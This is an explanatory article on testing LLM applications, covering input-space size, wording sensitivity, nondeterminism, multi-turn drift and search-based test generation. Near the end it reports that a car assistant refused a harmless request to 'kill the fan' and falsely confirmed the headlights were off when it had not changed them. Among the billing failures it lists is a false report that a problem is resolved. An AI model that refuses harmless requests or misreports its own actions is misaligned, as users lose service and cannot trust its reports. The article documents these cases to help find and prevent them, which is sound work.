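# Testing large language model applications when user inputs are effectively unbounded

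## What is being tested, and how large the input space is

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues a given passage one small piece at a time. Many companies now build products around LLMs, from support chats to coding tools, and most of these products accept whatever the user types, in any language and over any number of messages. Before release, a team can write a few hundred trial conversations by hand or generate a few hundred thousand by machine, but either way nearly everything that users could send remains untested. The team therefore has to draw conclusions about inputs it hasn't tried. How well it can do that depends first on what the product consists of and what its inputs are.

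### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application consists of the model, its instructions, the documents it can look up, its tools and filters, and the conversation history. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a small example, a support assistant that answers billing questions. The assistant reads the company's policy documents and a restricted summary of the customer's account. It can recommend that a member of staff take over, but it cannot change anything in the account. Suppose it handles one million conversations a month.

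Suppose a customer writes, "Why is my bill higher this month?" Ordinary code receives the message, checks who the customer is and fetches the account summary. Another part of the program searches the policy documents for relevant passages and assembles the prompt, the single text the model will read. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the passages, the account summary, the conversation so far and the new message. The model continues this text with a reply. Ordinary code then filters the reply and displays it on the customer's screen.

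*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an LLM application into three layers: the system shell (the ordinary code on the outside), prompt orchestration (the assembly of the prompt) and the inference core (the model itself). Each successive layer is less predictable and takes more resources to test. Conventional tests still work in the shell, where a programmer can check, for example, that the code fetches the right customer's account. But faults can also pass between layers. If the shell writes a date in the wrong format, the prompt will contain the wrong billing period, and the model may explain a charge from a month the customer didn't ask about.

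The model's input is the whole prompt, of which the customer's message is only a part. Ma and colleagues point out that the reply depends on the dialogue history, the state of the system and outside knowledge as well as on the latest message. The same seven words about a higher bill are therefore one input when the customer's discount has just expired and a different input when the company has charged twice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses agents, which are LLM applications that choose and call tools in a loop. Each tool result is a further input that the agent has to react to, and it can be noisy, incomplete or unexpected.

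The conversation so far is a difficult input to test because the application wrote part of it. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that later inputs in a dialogue often depend on earlier outputs. A tester can script three customer messages in advance, but if the assistant answers the first with an unexpected question, the next message no longer makes sense.

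### The terms

The exact version under test is the *configuration*: the model, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the retrieval sources, the tools and the filters. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. Dobslaw and colleagues hold that any change to the model, its settings or its instructions creates a new system under test, which may behave differently on the same input. This is stricter than ordinary practice, where testers tend to regard a changed setting as minor. Under their definition, a team that rewrites one sentence of the system prompt can no longer assume that last week's results hold.

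Dobslaw and colleagues also split a *test case* into four parts: the system under test, the goal, the oracle and the inputs. For the billing assistant, the goal might be that it never promises a refund the policy forbids. The input might be a two-message conversation about a late fee, with an account summary showing that the fee is 40 days old and a policy passage that allows refunds for 30 days. The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a test passed or failed (*From Untestable to Testable*, 2026). Here it could be a staff member who checks the reply against the 30-day rule. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the oracle's verdict, because an oracle can miss real failures and reject acceptable answers.

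Running a test case once also doesn't show whether the application handles that input reliably. An LLM can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the assistant may refuse the 40-day refund nine times and grant it the tenth. Dobslaw and colleagues warn that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice.

The standard definition of a *failure*, reproduced in imbus' *ISTQB® Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing*, is an event in which a system does not perform a required function within specified limits. For an LLM application, somebody has to write those limits down and grade failures by severity, because an awkward phrase matters less than a wrong statement about what the customer owes. In Zhao's sketch of a scale for the billing assistant, failures of severity 3 or higher include materially incorrect billing guidance,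 disclosure of private account information and a false report that the problem is resolved.

The *failure rate* is the share of conversations in actual use that contain a failure. At a million conversations a month, a rate of one in ten thousand means a hundred affected conversations. To measure the rate, a team must first define what counts as one conversation. In Zhao's definition, a conversation starts with a new billing dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to staff, or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a preset length limit. The team must also specify whether a handover counts as success, how to score a conversation the customer abandons, and what information the system discards between conversations. Two teams that make these choices differently can correctly report different failure rates for the same assistant.

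The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of what users ask and under what conditions. For the billing assistant, 30% of messages might be about unexpected charges, 4% might be in Spanish, and 0.1% might come from people closing the account of a relative who has died. Two groups of customers using the same configuration can encounter failures at quite different rates, because one group asks the questions that the assistant gets wrong much more often. Testers also need the profile to forecast failures in use from a sample of test conversations.

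### Counting the inputs

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 201,088 entries, so 200,000 is a fair round number. Take a message of 20 tokens, about fifteen English words. That is an ordinary length. In Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), *ThoughtTrace*, a collection of chats between 1,058 recruited people and 20 different models, the median user message has 13 tokens. If any token can stand in any position, the number of possible messages is

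200,000^20 = (2 × 10^5)^20 = 2^20 × 10^100 ≈ 10^106.

Nearly all of these are gibberish that no customer would type, so 10^106 is a poor measure of the problem. A more reasonable count includes only tokens that could plausibly come next. With ten plausible choices at each position, there are 10^20 messages. A machine running a thousand tests a second would take about three billion years to test them all.

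*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) offers a rough check on the figure of ten choices per position. It measures the branching factor of a model's own writing. The method averages the entropy of the model's output (a measure of how uncertain its wording is) over the length of the text, then converts the average into the number of equally likely next tokens that would carry the same uncertainty. For a model trained only to continue text, the factor was around 12 at the start of an output in some cases. After alignment tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions, it could be as low as 1.2. Neither figure applies directly to customers' messages, which are a different kind of text, but the 12 is probably the closer guide because a model at that stage imitates text that people wrote. The factor also tends to fall as a text goes on, which suggests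 that ten choices at all 20 positions is too many.

The table uses smaller numbers. It gives the count for one 20-token message and for conversations in which the customer sends three or six such messages.

| Choices per position | One message | Three messages | Six messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10^106 | 10^318 | 10^636 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^60 | 10^120 |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^57 |
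| 2 | 1 × 10^6 | 1 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^36 |

If each position in a message has only two choices, a single message has about a million possible forms, and a well-funded team could run every one. The team could not run every two-message conversation, because each added message multiplies the count by about a million. Three messages give about 10^18 combinations, even with only two choices per position.

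Conversations of that length are normal. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes card-support assistants at Nubank, a large Brazilian bank. The median conversation there had three messages from the customer, and 24% had six or more. In 89% of conversations the customer wrote at most 50 words in total, so 20 tokens per message is fairly long for this kind of service. Conversations with general chatbots are similar in length or longer. The 142,808 conversations in *ShareChat* (2025) average 4.62 turns, and Jin and colleagues found a median of eight, counting the user's messages and the replies separately.

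The table also leaves out everything in the prompt that the customer did not write. Each of the assistant's replies becomes part of the next input, and if a reply runs to 100 tokens with a branching factor of 1.2 throughout, there are the equivalent of 80 million equally likely replies to one message. If the retrieval step picks three passages out of 200, there are 1.3 million possible selections. The account summary also differs from customer to customer.

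The number of possible inputs is finite, because a model can process only so many tokens at once, but it is large enough that "effectively unbounded" seems a fair description. The limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is 1,050,000 tokens, according to the documentation of tiktoken-rs, a token-counting library. The number of token strings of that length has more than five million digits.

### Why a calculator is easier

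These numbers rule out testing every input, but that alone does not make testing hopeless. Simple programs also have enormous input spaces, and people test them successfully. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, so at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

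Dijkstra added that the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime. Its users still needed all of them to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. The billing assistant is in much the same position. Twelve million conversations a year, at three messages each, come to 36 million messages out of a possible 10^20. A test suite has to support a conclusion about the messages customers will send rather than cover the whole space, but the testers do not know exactly which messages those will be.

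Dijkstra concluded that sampling the multiplier from outside would never be convincing, because whole classes of critical cases could go untested. The only hope was to look at how the mechanism works inside. Suppose, for example, that a calculator program adds numbers of any length column by column, as children learn to do on paper. Each column involves two digits and possibly a carried one, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If the same few lines of code handle every column, 200 tests check those lines completely. A few dozen more can cover the places where columns meet and odd inputs, such as a carry that runs through a row of nines, numbers of unequal length, a minus sign or an empty field. The programmer then has good reason to trust the program's sum of two 40-digit numbers that nobody has ever added. Spacing needs hardly any tests if the code discards spaces, because "17+25" and "17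 + 25", to use Zhao's example, then become the same calculation.

The small suite is strong because the code shows why untried inputs must behave like the tried ones. The same is true of parts of the billing assistant, such as the code that fetches the account summary, which treats all account numbers alike. A tester can't find a comparable reason in the model, because its handling of late fees comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from code the tester could read. The assistant may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, even where a calculator-like program would treat both wordings as the same case.

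The usual measures of thoroughness don't help much either. Programmers often judge a test suite by coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have executed. A model performs much the same arithmetic on every message, so the first test already executes most of the code and later tests add almost nothing to the score. Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard exists for when a test suite for an agent is adequate. Practitioners rely instead on project-specific judgement, such as lists of edge cases, groups of similar queries, or a failure threshold they consider acceptable. Alcobaça and colleagues describe from practice how hand-written suites test only the scenarios their writers thought of, and so miss some of the situations real customers are in.

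A programmer who has checked the 200 column cases can explain why the next sum will be correct, but a tester who has seen the billing assistant correctly answer 200 questions about late fees can't explain why the next answer will be. The tester still needs a reason, if one exists, to treat those 200 answers as representative of the questions nobody has asked yet.

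## Why a tested input says little about similar inputs

When a program has too many inputs to list, testers conventionally divide them into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program should treat alike, and test one or two members of each. Suppose ordinary code, rather than a model, applied the billing company's 30-day rule for refunding late fees by comparing the fee's age in days with 30. Every age from 0 to 30 would lead to one branch of the program and every higher age to the other, so tests at 12 and 50 days could stand in for the rest. Negative numbers and empty fields would form two more classes, which the code should reject.

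Programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a class, for example by writing "less than 30" where the rule says "at most 30". Testers therefore add *boundary tests* at 29, 30 and 31 days. Seven tests now cover the rule quite well, because the code treats 12 days the same as 13, which a programmer can confirm by reading the comparison.

Customers may put the same question to a language model in different words. One writes, "Is a late fee from 31 days ago refundable?" Another writes, "I got charged a late fee 31 days back, can I have that money returned?" A human clerk would give both the same answer, but the model receives two different strings of tokens and computes the probabilities for each reply separately. Its training makes similar answers likely, but no code forces them to agree. The words "money returned" may also lead the retrieval step to a passage about returning goods, which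 would give the model a different policy. As Zhao puts it, two requests with the same meaning need not carry the same risk of failure. The tester also doesn't know where the boundaries are, since the answer could change between "refundable" and "returned" as well as between 30 and 31 days.

### Wording and format

In one of the best-known measurements of this effect, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied the format of prompts that contained a few worked examples, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model of that year, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats, according to Zhao. That is a worst case for a model several generations old, and the way researchers marked answers probably explains much of the spread in studies of this kind.

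*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. Many scoring programs use only the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or search its reply for a fixed pattern, so they can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. Under such scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

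Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates, which the researchers take as a sign of stability. This is less reassuring for a tester, because whether the model passed the other 27% depended on the template, and the 73% includes questions that the model got wrong every time.

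Average accuracy can stay about the same while individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, all run at temperature zero. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by less than five points. But for some models, on up to 23% of questions, the answer to the original wording was marked correct while most answers across all wordings were marked wrong, or the reverse. The strongest models were more consistent, with GPT-4.1 at 3% on school maths problems.

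*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up study by the same group, measured the share of each question's wordings that a model answers correctly. A language model wrote the rewordings, and other models removed any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with that filter on 97–98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked. The table gives the median across 18 to 21 models, typically with seven to ten wordings per question.

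| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |

These data also show that a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and fail it in another. Of the school maths questions that the median model answered correctly in the original wording, it got 18% wrong in at least one other wording. The share was 23% for tool calls and 65% on TruthfulQA. None of these benchmarks resembles a billing chat, so the percentages don't apply to one, but a team can't measure its own figure if it tests each question in only one wording.

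Most of the models in that study are small by current standards, and better models seem to be steadier. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger ones and after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, reports no statistically reliable shift in the overall behaviour of four recent models across 262 reworded prompts, though this result is again an average. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but draw out a wrong answer. Stronger models failed less often on any single rewording, but still had failures when the worst of several counted. A capable model therefore lowers the risk that an untried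 wording will fail, but the tester still has to measure by how much.

### Randomness in generation

Even the same input can produce different replies, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software normally draws one at random. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but replies can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* investigates why. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different replies. *GYROval* also quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

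According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the same input can produce different replies mainly because the load on the server changes. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the total because computers round after each addition. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A rounding difference many decimal places out can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

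Run-to-run noise therefore matters mainly when the model has more than one likely next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the noise is significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly matters for those near 0 or 1. Estimates of the overall effect vary. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks and saw accuracy vary by up to 15%. In newer data from Faghih and colleagues, two identical runs at temperature zero gave different verdicts on only 1.2–2.3% of school maths prompts, with no systematic change in accuracy.

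Faghih and colleagues also compared the effects of randomness and wording. At temperature 0.7, two replies by one Qwen-3 model to the same TruthfulQA prompt differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while replies to two different wordings of the prompt differed 17.2% of the time. Wording had a larger effect than randomness in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the exception was a model that got almost every question wrong.

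A team that runs its own model can remove the remaining noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that returns identical results however requests are batched, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Teams that rent a model from a provider usually have less control. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't accept a temperature of zero.

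Complete determinism would help with debugging, because a programmer could reproduce a failure exactly. It would help much less with prediction, because the tester would know only what the assistant says to one exact prompt, and the next customer would use other words. Testing at temperature zero can also hide how close a prompt is to failing. If the right reply is only slightly more probable than a wrong one, the prompt may pass every time, just as it would if the right reply were nearly certain.

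### Conversation history

So far each question has arrived complete, in one message, but many customers give the facts piece by piece. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* and found some of the largest effects of all. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including programming, database and maths tasks, into small pieces. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until he is ready. Later messages give his speed, the target and the melting rate.

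A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. After each reply, the software checked whether the tested model had given an answer, and ended the conversation if the answer was right. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three conditions: the original instruction, the pieces as a list in a single message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. In total, there were more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

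When the instruction was spread over a conversation, models performed 39% worse on average than with the original instruction. When the same pieces were listed in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues define a model's *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs of one instruction, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale.

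The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep that answer when the user supplied new facts. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the whole instruction came at once, but it helped little in conversation. About 30 points remained there even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero, probably because a small difference in an early reply changes the rest of the conversation.

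Real users don't hold back facts so strictly, and Laban and colleagues say their simulations do not represent real conversations. But the design also helped the models, which could try again after each message and always had everything they needed by the end. Limiting the length of conversations may not prevent the problem, because in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause it.

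A follow-up, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), added document retrieval, which brings the design closer to the billing assistant. The study split 750 questions that each require several facts, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven retrieval methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest. When it searched with all the messages, unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude hardly changed.

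Splitting the question into pieces caused part of this loss even without a conversation. When Handa and Azad listed the pieces in one message, a keyword-matching retrieval method found 18.6% of the supporting passages, down from 45.6% for the original question. Methods that first use a model to pick out the names or key terms in the query lost much less. In other cases, the system found every passage it needed during the conversation, but the model failed to combine them.

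The 11.7% drop is much smaller than the 39% drop, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to attribute the difference to newer models. One of the ten models, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points on average, so a large drop isn't inevitable, but its run-to-run unreliability still nearly doubled.

Evidence from other kinds of conversation supports the same conclusion. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote code over eight turns as the requirements changed, and on 40–73% of tasks they broke something that had worked earlier. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 two turns later. This second comparison is weaker evidence because a patient's later questions may be harder.

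A test in which the customer states the fee, its age and the request in one message is therefore poor evidence of how the billing assistant will handle a customer who opens with "my bill is wrong" and gives the details later. The median customer in Nubank's support chats sent three messages, so conversations of this second kind may well be the usual case.

### Changes that make results stale

The last cause is change over time. Even a thorough test of an input may no longer hold after the team or the model's provider changes the configuration. In the standard historical example, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, a finding by Chen and colleagues that *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts. Users saw the same model name throughout. OpenAI has since warned that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over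 time, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a `system_fingerprint` field that the company returns with replies to help developers track such changes. A team that stores this value with each test result can at least notice when some of its results may be out of date.

Changes meant to improve an application can also invalidate earlier test results. Faghih and colleagues examined 119 changes, such as moving to a larger model, switching on reasoning, or letting a program optimise the prompt. On TruthfulQA, prompt optimisation raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 56.7%. Answers became more reliable across wordings for 40% of questions and less reliable for 18%. Switching on reasoning in six Qwen-3 models lowered accuracy on MMLU by only 3 points, but results improved on 25% of questions and got worse on 32%.

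Some of that movement is noise. Repeating an unchanged run on the school maths questions shifted the measured reliability of 6–12% of them. The remaining movement is still large enough that a team can't infer from a better average that inputs that passed before will still pass. A new system prompt might improve the assistant's answers about unexpected charges but worsen its answers about late fees.

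Changes to the documents can also change the right answer. If the company extends the refund period from 30 days to 45, a refusal at 40 days is no longer correct, and the team must update the oracle as well as rerun the test. Even a document on another subject can affect the response if the retrieval step starts to select it instead of the refund policy. Zhao recommends distinguishing between changes in the service, in its users and in the measurement, because each can invalidate a different part of the evidence.

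### Groups with a failure probability

Testers can still group inputs by meaning, such as questions about refunds for late fees, and use the 30-day limit to choose cases at 29, 30 and 31 days. But they can no longer infer from one result how the whole group will perform. In conventional code, the members of a correctly drawn group all pass or all fail. With a language model, each group has a probability of failure between 0 and 1, which the team has to estimate.

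Zhao separates how often a request occurs from the ways in which users express it. Let P(d) be the share of conversations that contain request d, and K(x|d) the share of those in which the customer uses the concrete input x, including its wording and context. Let f(x) be the chance that the application fails on x. Then

failure probability of the group: p(d) = Σₓ K(x|d) · f(x)

overall failure rate: Σ_d P(d) · p(d)

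Suppose 70% of customers with a late-fee question use wordings on which the assistant fails 1% of the time, and the other 30% use wordings on which it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate for these questions is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. If they make up 5% of a million monthly conversations, with one request per conversation, the assistant fails on about 1,850 of them. A team that tested only the common wordings would have predicted about 500 failures.

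The average over all groups can also hide differences in consistency. For example, two assistants could each answer 90% of questions correctly on average. Assistant A always succeeds on 80 of 100 questions and succeeds on half the wordings of the other 20, while assistant B succeeds on 90% of the wordings of every question. If five customers ask the same randomly chosen question in five independently chosen wordings, the chance that all five get a right answer is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 81% for A and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for B. Faghih and colleagues found that two Llama models with almost equal average success on MMLU differed by 10 points on this measure. For a billing service, where a customer may not notice a wrong answer, this consistency probably matters more than occasional success on a harder question.

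Estimating p(d) takes several runs per group, and it is usually better to spread them over different wordings than to repeat one. When Faghih and colleagues replaced five samples of one wording with one sample each of five wordings, the share of questions answered correctly all five times fell by between 0.5 and 11.3 points. Repeating a single prompt had made the models look more dependable than they were. Testing two wordings for each of half the questions takes as many runs as testing one wording for all of them, and on most of the benchmarks it estimated average success about as precisely as a conventional benchmark run.

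Repeated runs of one input are still useful for measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the input produces a given behaviour when the model is sampled once. Some failures appear only after thousands of samples of one prompt. Common tools offer little support for repeated runs. Dobslaw and colleagues examined six open-source testing frameworks and found that none had an explicit mechanism for combining several runs of the same input under one configuration.

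The estimate also depends on which wordings the team puts in the group. Paraphrases are easy to generate with a language model, but they tend to be fluent and complete, and Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that theirs only approximate what real users write. A message that says only "late fee??" also belongs in the group.

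## Generating test inputs systematically

A tester can describe messages by features such as topic, tone and language, and have a program write messages that fit the descriptions, so that no one has to write messages like "late fee??" one at a time. Even a modest set of features allows more combinations than a team can run, so methods for generating inputs differ mainly in how they pick the combinations to test.

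### Templates and covering arrays

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, an early method for generating test inputs systematically, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They built it for the language software of the time, such as programs that label a tweet as positive or negative. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or spelling mistakes, and whose columns are three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test might add an insult to a complaint and check that the program doesn't rate the complaint as more positive.

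Templates can generate test sentences in bulk. For example, "I didn't love the food" can be turned into a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing, which a program fills with every combination from three word lists. Google's commercial sentiment analysis service failed 76.4% of negation tests generated this way. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList, a tool for creating such tests, found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. The models tested are long obsolete, but a billing team could use the same method today. The drawback is that three lists of 20 entries already produce 8,000 sentences, all with the same structure.

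Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. Studies from 1999 to 2004 by NIST, the US standards agency, found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most software failures, according to the summary in NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. NIST (2016) knew of no failure that needed more than six. A team can therefore find most faults in ordinary software with a *covering array*, a list of tests that together contain every pair or triple of values, even if the list leaves out most full combinations.

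Suppose the billing team describes each message by four features with three values each. There are 3^4 = 81 combinations, but nine tests contain every pair:

| Test | Topic | Tone | Language | Error in message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unexpected charge | neutral | English | none |
| 2 | unexpected charge | angry | Spanish | typos |
| 3 | unexpected charge | chatty | mixed | date missing |
| 4 | late fee | neutral | Spanish | date missing |
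| 5 | late fee | angry | mixed | none |
| 6 | late fee | chatty | English | typos |
| 7 | double payment | neutral | mixed | typos |
| 8 | double payment | angry | English | date missing |
| 9 | double payment | chatty | Spanish | none |

Four features with three values each form six pairs of features. Each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, for a total of 54. Each test covers six of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least nine tests. The nine tests here cover each combination exactly once. Covering every combination of values for every three features takes 27 tests.

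The reduction in tests grows with the number of features. Six features with 12, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 values have 28,800 combinations. A pairwise suite needs at least 12 × 6 = 72 tests, and a suite that covers all triples needs at least 12 × 6 × 5 = 360. Tools such as ACTS and PICT, which both appear in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), generate the arrays automatically.

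For ordinary software, NIST describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though they aren't guaranteed to find every defect. Such tests are much weaker evidence for a language model, because the listed values don't fully determine the outcome. If an ordinary program fails whenever the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, any test that meets both conditions will expose the fault. The billing assistant can pass test 4 in the table and still fail on other Spanish messages about a late fee.

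*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much a small test suite can miss in models that answer questions about images. For each of 1,500 questions, it degraded both the image (e.g. with blur) and the text (e.g. with typos) in 400 combinations of type and strength. Running all 400 showed what any smaller selection would have missed. In two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed every image-only and text-only test failed when some image and text changes were combined. A pairwise suite of 25 combinations found only 53–57% of these questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

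Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined runs on those questions failed. An affected question therefore failed, on average, in fewer than ten of its 400 combinations, which 25 tests can easily miss. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may well fail less often. But failures this sparse would be hard to find with a covering array in any model.

### Letting a score guide the search

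A covering array is fixed in advance, whereas search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next inputs. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied search-based testing to LLM applications, including an in-car assistant that recommends places to go.

The tester first lists the features a request can have. The in-car assistant had 13, including the type of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating, politeness, slang and typical speech-recognition errors. The program draws 20 of the roughly 11.7 million possible combinations at random and removes contradictions, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. A language model then uses each combination and ten example requests to write a message of at most 12 words. For a polite request about an Italian bar, it might write, "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

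The program gives each of the assistant's replies two scores between 0 and 1. A judge rates the wording, and a formula compares the venues in the answer with the features in the request. A score below 0.75 on either counts as a failure. The program then selects combinations that scored badly, swaps features between them and occasionally changes one at random. If requests for an Italian restaurant and a German bar both scored badly, the next round might try an Italian bar. The program discards near-duplicates, tests the new messages, keeps the 20 that drew the worst replies and repeats the cycle until time runs out.

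Sorokin and colleagues tested this assistant, a more complex industrial one from BMW, and six language models that received harmful requests. They compared STELLAR with random selection and a covering array for four-way combinations. For the harmful requests, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a grid of features without feedback. In the same time, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. Some of these failures will be errors by the judge, which agreed only moderately well with human raters on navigation.

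A BMW testing expert thought all nine types of failure in the industrial assistant were realistic. Earlier testing had missed two of them. In one, the assistant misread a garbled venue name, and in the other, it showed the driver technical text, such as an instruction to apply a payment filter.

A search that follows bad scores tends to return to the same weakness, so several hundred failures may have only a few causes. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026) describes STELLAR-D, which addresses this by keeping an archive of the failures found so far and rewarding new messages for differing from them in meaning. It also regularly replaces the least useful messages with fresh ones. In the "greedy" variant, the program draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one least like the failures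 in the archive.

The researchers ran more than a million tests on five applications, two of which control functions such as windows and lights. To compare the variety of failures each method found, they pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones into clusters, and counted how many clusters appeared in an equal-sized sample from each method. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on four of the applications.

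| Application | Failures found: STELLAR / greedy STELLAR-D / random | Share of clusters reached: STELLAR / greedy STELLAR-D / random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 216 / 114 / 77 | 58% / 69% / 76% |
| Navigation, open version | 47 / 42 / 22 | 70% / 88% / 81% |
| Navigation, BMW | 152 / 134 / 103 | 95% / 98% / 95% |
| Car functions, open version | 82 / 43 / 19 | 42% / 44% / 49% |

Across all five applications and all models, greedy STELLAR-D and random selection both reached 78% of the clusters on average, and STELLAR reached 72%. The guided methods found more failures, but these were no more varied than the same number found at random. With two of the three models tested on the fifth application, BMW's prototype for car functions, the guided methods did not find significantly more failures than the unguided ones.

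Even so, the individual failures are useful to developers. The BMW prototype refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it interpreted "kill" as a threat. It also confirmed that the headlights were off when it had not changed them. A billing assistant that falsely tells a customer the problem is resolved would make the same kind of mistake.

### Simulated users

STELLAR and STELLAR-D write single messages. In longer conversations, scripted messages soon stop fitting the assistant's replies, so testers can use a *simulated user*, a language model that is given a personality, a goal and some facts. It reads each reply and writes the customer's next message. For the billing assistant, the instructions might describe an impatient customer who wants a refund of a 40-day-old late fee but gives the date only when asked.

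Alcobaça and colleagues report how Nubank screens new versions of its card-support assistants this way before customers see them. The bank uses Snowglobe, a commercial simulator whose maker employs two of the study's authors. Snowglobe uses a description of the assistant and its tools to plan a mix of situations and writing styles, then creates simulated customers to match. When the assistant calls a tool that would read or change customer records, the simulator intercepts the call and returns an invented result that fits the conversation so far. The team states in advance what a change should improve, runs the old and new versions against the same simulator settings, and sends the new version to a live trial only if it meets the criterion.

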